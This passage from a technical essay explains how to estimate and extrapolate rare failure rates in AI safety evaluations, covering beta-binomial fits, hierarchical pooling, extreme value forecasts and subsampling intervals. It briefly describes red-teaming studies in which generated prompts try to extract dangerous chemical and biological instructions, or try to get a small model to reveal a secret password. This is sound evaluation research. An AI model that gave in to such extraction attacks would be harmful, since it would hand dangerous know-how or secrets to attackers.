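The delta method, both bootstraps and a posterior with weak priors give roughly these intervals. The second interval is right by luck. The third understates the risk by more than 40 percentage points, and using more prompts would narrow it around the wrong answer. The fitted upper quantiles are also wrong. In the third population, the true 99th percentile is 20%, but the fitted one is about 45%.

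Kazdan and colleagues show that even with unlimited outputs, the forecast converges to that of the best-fitting beta curve, which may differ from the true value. They also describe how a small budget can mislead when 1 − R(N) is the sum of two power laws, because a large term that shrinks quickly dominates at first and a small term that shrinks slowly dominates later.

This can badly affect coverage, as it did in a related model of judge errors. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) fits a beta-binomial model to repeated judgments, assuming that a judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. In seven settings on a hard benchmark, the judge accepted wrong answers more often, and the intervals contained neither of its error rates in any of them. In the other 14 settings, the intervals contained the false acceptance rate in 12 and the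 false rejection rate in all 14.

### Checking the fit

The simplest check of the fit compares the observed counts with the counts the model predicts. In the third population above, the fitted curve predicts about 67 prompts with between one and nine failures, but a typical sample has only about nine such prompts. A chi-squared test would easily reject that fit. A *posterior predictive check* makes the same comparison using data simulated from the posterior.

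Feng and colleagues combined the chi-squared test with the posterior predictive check, and nine of their 12 fits passed. They note that SABER stayed fairly accurate where the fit failed. But the three combinations with the lowest chi-squared p-values also had the three largest forecasting errors, in the same order, and all three forecasts were too low. Two of these fits failed or were marginal, and the third passed only because the posterior predictive check offset its chi-squared p-value of 0.022. Combining the tests this way also assumes they are independent, although both use the same counts.

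Evaluators can also check the model by fitting it to the first ten outputs per prompt and predicting how many prompts will fail within 100 outputs. They can then see whether the forecast changes when they use a distribution with a different shape. Feng and colleagues describe a version in which a share π of prompts never fails, so R(N) levels off at 1 − π instead of approaching 100%. Schaeffer and colleagues needed an extra parameter that caps the failure probability, often at 1% or 10%, to get good fits, but Kazdan and colleagues found that a similar parameter did not improve their predictions.

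No such check can distinguish the first two populations in the table. With a failure probability of 1 in 100,000, the roughly 900 nearly safe prompts would produce about one failure in 90,000 outputs. Yet R(100,000) is 10% in the first population and 67% in the second. Only many more outputs from the prompts without failures, or a method such as importance sampling, would show the difference. Angell and colleagues found many rare failures, so it is risky to assume that prompts without observed failures have a failure probability of zero. Deconvolution without a fixed shape at least shows the full range of answers that fit the data, and extreme value models assume a shape only for the upper tail.

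### Partial pooling across groups

The same idea applies to groups of prompts. A *hierarchical model* treats the group failure rates as draws from a common distribution, which it estimates along with them. A typical version is

k_g ~ Binomial(n_g, μ_g)

ln[μ_g / (1 − μ_g)] = β₀ + β₁x_g + u_g

u_g ~ Normal(0, σ²)

where k_g is the number of failures in n_g outputs from group g, each to a different prompt. The left side of the second line is the *log-odds* of failure. The covariate x_g is something known about the group, such as how much training text exists in its language. The term u_g covers differences that the covariate doesn't explain.

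The model pulls each group's estimate towards the rate predicted for groups with the same covariate value. This partial pooling is strongest when σ is small or the group has few outputs. If a rare language has little data, its estimate can draw on data from other rare languages instead of from English.

*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock et al., 2025) applies such models to AI evaluations at the UK AI Security Institute. In one example, four AI models attempted 165 agent tasks of varying difficulty, and two of the models were run at several levels of reasoning effort. Most tasks had success rates of 0 or 1. A beta-binomial model with difficulty and reasoning effort as covariates was estimated to predict new data more accurately than a binomial model with the same covariates. The institute's software, also called HiBayES, fits these models to evaluation logs, and its documentation advises exploring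 the data and candidate models first.

*Statistical Uncertainty Quantification for Aggregate Performance Metrics in Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2025) notes that hierarchical models can represent correlations between tasks that a simple bootstrap ignores, but they take more computation and their priors can be hard to choose. In *Why Hierarchical Structure Matters for Uncertainty Quantification in Agentic AI Evaluation*, estimates of the effect of reasoning were four times less sensitive to the amount of data under hierarchical models than under the cluster bootstrap. This stability is useful, but a strong prior can produce it even when the estimate is wrong.

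### When pooling hides an exceptional group

Suppose an evaluator samples 200 outputs in each of 20 languages. Nineteen of the languages have a true failure rate of 0.5% and produce 18 failures in total, with at most three in any one language. The twentieth has a true rate of 4% and produces eight failures, which gives an exact interval of 1.7% to 7.7%. If the evaluator fits a beta distribution to all 20 rates and treats the fitted distribution as known, the pooled estimate for the twentieth language is 2.2%. Its interval, 1.0% to 3.8%, is narrower than the exact one but lies entirely below the true rate.

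A tight prior on σ makes this much worse. Two of Luettgau and colleagues' examples use a half-normal prior with scale 0.1, which implies that the odds typically differ between groups by about 10%. Their groups had hundreds or thousands of questions and the outcomes were common, so the data could outweigh that prior. Eight failures are too few to do so, and with the same prior the estimate for the twentieth language would be below 1%.

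The prior on the overall rate needs similar care. In their comparison of two models, Luettgau and colleagues centre it on 50%, with a standard deviation of 1 on the log-odds scale. With that prior, the most probable failure rate after 3,000 outputs with no failures would be about 0.2%, twice the exact 95% upper bound. They recommend simulating data from the priors before fitting, which would expose both problems.

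Luettgau and colleagues also call two models equivalent when the narrower of their posterior intervals lies entirely inside the wider one. This rule is unsafe for rare failures. A model with no failures in 3,000 outputs has an exact interval of 0 to 0.12%, which lies inside the interval of 0 to 11.6% for a model with no failures in 30. The two would count as equivalent, but the second could still be far more dangerous.

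Covariates help only if the model describes their effects correctly. *A Bayesian Hierarchical Hurdle Beta-Binomial Model for Survey-Weighted Bounded Counts* (2026) tests this in simulations based on childcare enrolment in US states. Coverage was close to nominal when the model was correct, but coverage for the effect of poverty fell to between 0.5% and 30% when the model wrongly treated that effect as the same in every state. A safety evaluation could have the same problem if its model treats a kind of prompt as raising the risk equally in every language when it doesn't.

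An evaluator can look for exceptional groups by leaving out one group at a time and predicting its failures from the rest. From the other 19 languages, the evaluator would predict about one failure in 200 outputs, and eight or more would occur only about once in 100,000 tests. A wider prior on σ, or a distribution for u_g with heavier tails than the normal, would pull such a group's estimate less strongly toward those of the other groups. For a claim about the worst group, the evaluator should also report the unpooled exact bounds, which do not assume that the groups resemble one another.

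## Extrapolating to quantiles beyond the evaluation set

A widely used model receives far more prompts than any evaluation contains, so the riskiest prompt it meets is probably riskier than any the evaluator tested. A developer might therefore ask what failure probability only one prompt in 100,000 exceeds. A random sample of 1,000 prompts includes a prompt that risky only about 1% of the time. Otherwise, the quantile lies above the failure probability of every tested prompt, where the sample has no data. By the rule of three, an upper bound valid for every possible distribution would take about 300,000 prompts. Estimating the quantile from 1,000 prompts requires an assumption about the shape of the tail, which usually comes from extreme value theory.

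### Three kinds of tail

The theory starts from the highest of n independent values. Fisher and Tippett, and later Gnedenko, showed that if this maximum has a stable distribution for large n, after suitable shifting and rescaling, there is only one family it can belong to. *EAGLE* (2026), which applies the theory to industrial defects, gives the family as

G(x) = exp[ −(1 + γx)^(−1/γ) ]

The *tail index* γ determines how quickly quantiles rise as they become rarer:

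- If γ is positive, the tail is heavy, and each tenfold step in rarity multiplies the quantile by about 10^γ.
- If γ is zero, the tail is roughly exponential, and each tenfold step adds about the same amount.
- If γ is negative, the values have an upper limit, and the steps shrink as the quantile approaches it.

Failure probabilities cannot exceed 1, so the tail index of their distribution cannot be positive, but a heavy-tailed distribution may still fit them well over a limited range.

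The same theory gives a model for everything above a high threshold u, the *generalised Pareto distribution*. For x above u, the tail share is

S(x) ≈ S(u) × [1 + γ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/γ)

where σ is a scale, and the expression becomes S(u) × e^(−(x − u)/σ) when γ is zero. Solving for x gives the upper quantile:

q_α ≈ u + (σ/γ) × [ (S(u)/α)^γ − 1 ]

Suppose ten of 1,000 prompts have failure probabilities above 23%, and σ is 5 percentage points. The answer then depends on γ:

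| Tail index γ | Exceeded by 1 in 1,000 | Exceeded by 1 in 100,000 |
|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 32% | 42% |
| 0 | 35% | 58% |
| 0.2 | 38% | 98% |

The three tails are almost the same within the range of the data but very different beyond it. With ten values above the threshold, the usual estimate of γ has a standard error of about 0.3. Even if u and σ were known exactly, the 95% interval for the one-in-100,000 quantile would run from 31% to the maximum of 100%. Reducing the standard error to 0.05 would take about 400 values above the threshold, which here means 40,000 prompts.

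### Forecasting from the ten riskiest prompts

Jones and colleagues avoid estimating γ by transforming the failure probabilities and assuming that the transformed values have a tail index of zero. For an evaluation of n prompts and a deployment of D prompts, the method has five steps:

1. Compute p_i for each of the n prompts.
2. Transform it to a score, ψ_i = −ln(−ln p_i). The score rises with p_i and has no upper limit, because it goes to infinity as p_i approaches 1.
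3. Take the ten highest scores, and give the i-th highest an estimated tail share of i/(n + 1).
4. Fit a straight line, ln(tail share) = aψ + b, to these ten points by least squares.
5. Find the score at which the line reaches a tail share of 1/D, which is −(ln D + b)/a, and convert it back to a probability.

A straight line in these units means that −ln q_α follows a power law. Suppose one prompt in 100 has a failure probability above one in a million, and one in 1,000 has a failure probability above one in 10,000. Then −ln q_α has fallen by a third, from 13.8 to 9.2. If it falls by a third each time the fraction of prompts shrinks tenfold, one prompt in 10,000 has a failure probability above 0.2%, and one in 100,000 has a failure probability above 1.7%.

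Jones and colleagues expect a straight line partly by analogy. A language model's log-loss in training falls as a power of the computation used, and they suggest that searching more prompts for the riskiest one resembles using more computation. The mathematical support is firmer close to p = 1, where any beta distribution of failure probabilities produces a straight line with slope −b. But forecasts for a safe model concern much lower probabilities, where the line is an empirical pattern.

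Jones and colleagues' main test used instructions for making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. For each substance, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts to extract them. From evaluation sets of 100 to 1,000 of these prompts, the researchers forecast the highest failure probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others, for two Claude models and their base versions. They usually defined a failure as the model producing one specific sentence, or a keyword within it, because they could compute that probability exactly from the model's token probabilities, without sampling.

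The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time and too low 34% of the time. A log-normal baseline, which fits a normal distribution to all the scores instead of a line to the top ten, was too low 72% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, compared with 2.4 for the baseline. If these figures cover the same forecasts, the 28% that were off by more than a factor of ten missed by an average of at least 3.5 orders of magnitude. Such misses may not matter in practice, because many of the probabilities were tiny and the average error in the probabilities themselves was under 2 percentage points. Still, forecasts miss by more than the method's typical error too often for it to serve as a reliable margin.

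In a smaller test, closer to an ordinary safety evaluation, Jones and colleagues sampled 100 or 500 Claude 3.5 Haiku outputs for each of 10,000 prompts and counted those containing the keyword. Their forecasts of the riskiest prompt's failure probability were off by an average of 17 percentage points, and correctly predicted whether it would exceed 50% in 75% of cases. Angell and colleagues use importance-sampling estimates as the input to such forecasts, which reduces the compute needed for repeated sampling.

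Jones and colleagues give only point forecasts and list uncertainty estimates among the improvements still to be made.

### What an interval would have to include

*Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) analyses the errors of this forecast, and its results can be used to calculate how wide an interval should be. If the tail of the scores is exactly straight, the most accurate unbiased forecast is the tenth-highest score plus a multiple of the average amount by which the nine higher scores exceed it.

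For a forecast from 1,000 prompts to 100,000, about 78% of the error variance comes from estimating the slope of the tail from ten scores. Another 21% comes from the deployment, because the riskiest of 100,000 prompts varies from one draw to the next. The remaining 1% comes from the position of the tenth-highest score. In the example above, where one prompt in 100,000 exceeds 1.7%, a 95% interval for the failure probability of the riskiest deployment prompt would run from roughly 0.1% to 50%. Even if the tail were known exactly, the interval would still run from 0.6% to 12%. An interval for the quantile q_α doesn't need to allow for variation between draws, because the quantile is a fixed property of the population.

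Forecasts for real models also depend on which prompts are in the evaluation set. When Jones and colleagues forecast the tail share above a threshold, the average error was 0.8 orders of magnitude. Averaging the forecasts from many random evaluation sets reduced it to about 0.4. A developer has only one evaluation set, so an interval has to allow for the larger error.

Fitting a line by least squares also biases the forecasts upward. Schwarzer and Niekum show that, on a straight tail, the method of Jones and colleagues estimates the riskiest of 100,000 prompts to be about as risky as the riskiest of 460,000 would be on average. This may partly explain why only 34% of the original forecasts were too low. Reading the line at a slightly less extreme tail share removes the bias but not the noise.

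Using more of the scores reduces the noise. In the example, using the top fifty instead of the top ten narrows the interval to roughly 0.2% to 20%. But the top fifty of 1,000 scores reach down to the 95th percentile, so the forecast then assumes that the tail is straight from there on. If the tail curves, a line through more points fits the extreme end worse. The evaluator has to choose the number of points, and an interval calculated as if that number were given leaves out the error the choice may cause. Repeating the forecast with ten, twenty and fifty points is a simple way to check how much it depends on that choice.

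The remaining source of error is the assumption that the tail is straight. Schwarzer and Niekum tested the forecast on real user prompts from WildChat marked as toxic. They defined a prompt's risk as the probability that the reply begins with an offensive word. The forecast for the riskiest prompt was too low for all eleven models, which ranged from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, chosen to show a large error, a forecast from 250 prompts to 2,050 was too low by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

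These results are the opposite of those of Jones and colleagues, whose forecasts were more often too high. The prompts may explain the difference. Each of their forecasts used prompts that one model had written from one instruction about one substance, while WildChat contains prompts from many users on many topics. If so, the WildChat result is the better guide to real traffic.

An evaluator with many prompts can test an interval by computing it from small random subsets and checking how often it contains the highest value among the remaining prompts. The 100,000 prompts per substance would be enough to test hundredfold extrapolations this way, but not to test whether the tail keeps its shape beyond 100,000 prompts.

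### Why the bootstrap fails for a maximum

Redrawing the prompts can't replace this algebra because, as Hesterberg warned, the bootstrap fails for a maximum. *CLT and Edgeworth Expansion for m-out-of-n Bootstrap Estimators of The Studentized Median* (2025) gives a short proof using scores spread evenly up to an unknown limit. As n grows, the gap between the limit and the highest score, multiplied by n, approaches an exponential distribution, which gives a value of exactly zero no probability. But the bootstrap version of the gap is zero whenever a redrawn sample includes the highest score, which happens about 63% of the time even in very large samples.

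The usual fix is to redraw fewer prompts, which is called the *m out of n bootstrap* (here m is the size of the redrawn sample, not the number of outputs per prompt). When 50 prompts are redrawn from 1,000, the sample includes the riskiest prompt only about 5% of the time, so the maxima spread over many observed values. *Subsampling* is closely related but draws the smaller sample without replacement. According to *Bootstrap Methods in Econometrics* (2018), Swanepoel published conditions in 1986 under which the smaller redraws consistently estimate the distribution of a maximum. The size of the redrawn sample must grow with n, but its ratio to n must shrink to zero.

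However, the smaller samples show how the maximum of 50 prompts varies, and the evaluator wants to know about the maximum of 1,000 or 100,000. Extrapolating to these larger samples again depends on the tail index γ. If γ is zero, the maximum of a larger sample is higher but varies by about the same amount. If γ is 0.5, the maximum of a sample 20 times larger varies about 4.5 times as much, and if γ is −0.5, it varies about 4.5 times less. *Subsampling weakly dependent times series and application to extremes* (2010) uses the median of the subsample maxima to estimate their centre and the distance between two of their quantiles to estimate their scale.

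The evaluator can also simulate from a fitted tail. *Extremal Quantile Regression* (2016) describes the *extremal bootstrap*, in which the evaluator estimates the tail index, draws artificial samples from an extreme value distribution with that index, and recomputes the statistic for each sample. These samples can contain values above the observed maximum. The method is more accurate than subsampling if its assumptions hold, but subsampling does not require the prompts to be independent. Neither method accounts for a tail that changes shape beyond the data.

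### When the failure probabilities are estimates

Most evaluators can only estimate each failure probability from a limited number of outputs. *Inference on Extreme Quantiles of Unobserved Individual Heterogeneity* (Morozov, 2023) gives confidence intervals for extreme quantiles in this situation. Morozov studies economic quantities such as firm productivity and does not test the method on language models.

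Let M be the highest of the n estimates and G the gap between the highest and the third-highest. Morozov considers the ratio

T = (q_α − M) / G

The unknown scale of the tail affects the top and bottom of the ratio equally, so it cancels. In large samples, the distribution of T depends only on γ and on l = αn, the number of prompts expected above the quantile. If c_L and c_U are the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of T, the 95% interval for q_α is

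M + c_L × G to M + c_U × G

Subsampling supplies the two percentiles without an estimate of γ:

1. Draw many subsamples of b prompts without replacement.
2. In each subsample, compute its own highest estimate M_b and gap G_b.
3. From the full sample, read off the quantile that a fraction l/b of prompts exceed. This stands in for the unknown quantile.
4. Compute (quantile − M_b) / G_b in each subsample, and take the percentiles of the results.

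For the one-in-1,000 quantile and 1,000 prompts, l is 1. With subsamples of 100, step 3 uses the one-in-100 quantile, which is roughly the tenth-highest of the 1,000 estimates. Each subsample is therefore a version of the original problem at a tenth of the size, with a known answer.

This imitation limits how far the method can extrapolate. For the one-in-100,000 quantile, l is 0.01, a hundredfold extrapolation. Imitating that within 1,000 prompts requires subsamples of at most ten, which are too small to represent a tail. Even the one-in-10,000 quantile requires subsamples of at most 100. The evaluator could instead estimate γ and simulate T from its theoretical distribution, but Morozov advises this only for large samples.

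Morozov's main simulations used samples of 200 or 2,000 units, with ten measurements per unit and true values from a heavy-tailed distribution (γ = 0.25). The new intervals had good coverage at the highest quantiles, up to the 99.9th percentile. Intervals designed for quantiles nearer the middle, with or without correction for noise, fell sharply in both width and coverage there, most clearly with 200 units. At lower quantiles, with more than about 100 estimates above them, estimation noise somewhat reduced the coverage of the recommended version. These tests extrapolated at most fivefold, so they give little support for extrapolating a hundredfold.

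Extrapolation requires the noisy estimates to have nearly the same extreme tail as the true values. The condition for central quantiles is different, because there noise causes a bias that a correction can largely remove. The tail requirement is mild when the true values have no upper limit, because the highest values are far apart and noise rarely changes the tail much. If the true values do have an upper limit, the highest ones crowd together just below it, and even small noise can exceed the gaps between them.

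For normal noise, Morozov's sufficient condition is that the number of outputs per prompt, m, grows faster than roughly n^(−2γ) × ln n. If failure probabilities follow a beta distribution, γ is −1/b, so the condition depends on how sharply prompts thin out near 1:

| Beta parameter b | Tail index | m must outgrow | Value at n = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −1/4 | √n × ln n | about 220 |
| 2 | −1/2 | n × ln n | about 6,900 |
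| 1 | −1 | n² × ln n | about 6.9 million |

These rates are asymptotic, so they don't give minimum sample sizes, but they show how quickly the required sampling grows. They also cover the worst case for how noise depends on the true value. Yes-or-no outputs are less noisy close to p = 1, because a prompt that nearly always fails gives a nearly exact estimate. That doesn't help if the riskiest prompts of a fairly safe model fail at most 10% of the time, since the noise there does not vanish.

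Converting the estimates to the scores used by Jones and colleagues removes the upper limit, but a prompt that fails in all m outputs then gets an infinite score, even if its true failure probability is only 95%. A prompt with no failures gets a score of minus infinity, so when failures are very rare there may be fewer than ten finite scores to fit.

### Groups with different tails

Extreme value methods extend the tail that the sample happens to show, and a different group of prompts may take over further out. If group g has traffic share w_g and tail share S_g(x), the tail share for all traffic is

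S(x) = Σ_g w_g S_g(x)

As x rises, the group with the slowest-falling S_g eventually dominates the sum, however small its traffic.

Suppose 99.9% of traffic is ordinary, with a fraction e^(−x/0.01) of prompts having a risk above x, and 0.1% is risky, with a fraction e^(−x/0.1) above x. Risky prompts make up only 6% of the prompts above the level that about one prompt in 100 exceeds, but nearly all of those above the one-in-100,000 level. The true one-in-100,000 quantile is 46%, but extrapolating from a perfect fit to the ordinary prompts would give 12%. In about half of evaluations with 1,000 prompts, none of the ten highest values comes from the risky group. The fit then looks good, and no interval computed from those ten values shows that a riskier group exists.

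Schwarzer and Niekum include such hidden groups in their analysis. If a kind of prompt makes up a share ε of traffic, the chance that it is absent from n evaluation prompts but present among D deployment prompts is

(1 − ε)^n × [1 − (1 − ε)^D]

If a kind of prompt makes up one in 10,000, there is a 90% chance that 1,000 evaluation prompts include none of that kind while 100,000 deployment prompts include at least one. Replacing the straight line with a generalised Pareto fit does not help, because neither fit has any data from the missing kind.

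They change the model instead of the forecast, fine-tuning it so that a line through its highest evaluation scores predicts its highest deployment scores. They tested this on a small model that had to keep a password secret. Optimised attacks made up 0.32% of prompts, so evaluation sets of 44 prompts usually contained none. Training reduced the squared forecast error about 60-fold on new passwords. However, it required large training sets that already contained the attacks, so the result does not show that the forecast would be accurate for a kind of attack nobody had thought of.

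If the evaluator can identify the risky group in advance, sampling it separately is a simpler remedy. In the example, the group makes up one prompt in 1,000, so the one-in-100,000 quantile of all traffic is the one-in-100 quantile within the group, as long as ordinary prompts contribute almost nothing at that level. With 1,000 prompts from the risky group and accurately known failure probabilities, the order-statistic interval would run from about 40% to 57%, without any assumption about the shape of that group's tail. The evaluator still needs such an assumption for the ordinary prompts, because showing that they contribute almost nothing requires extrapolating their tail.
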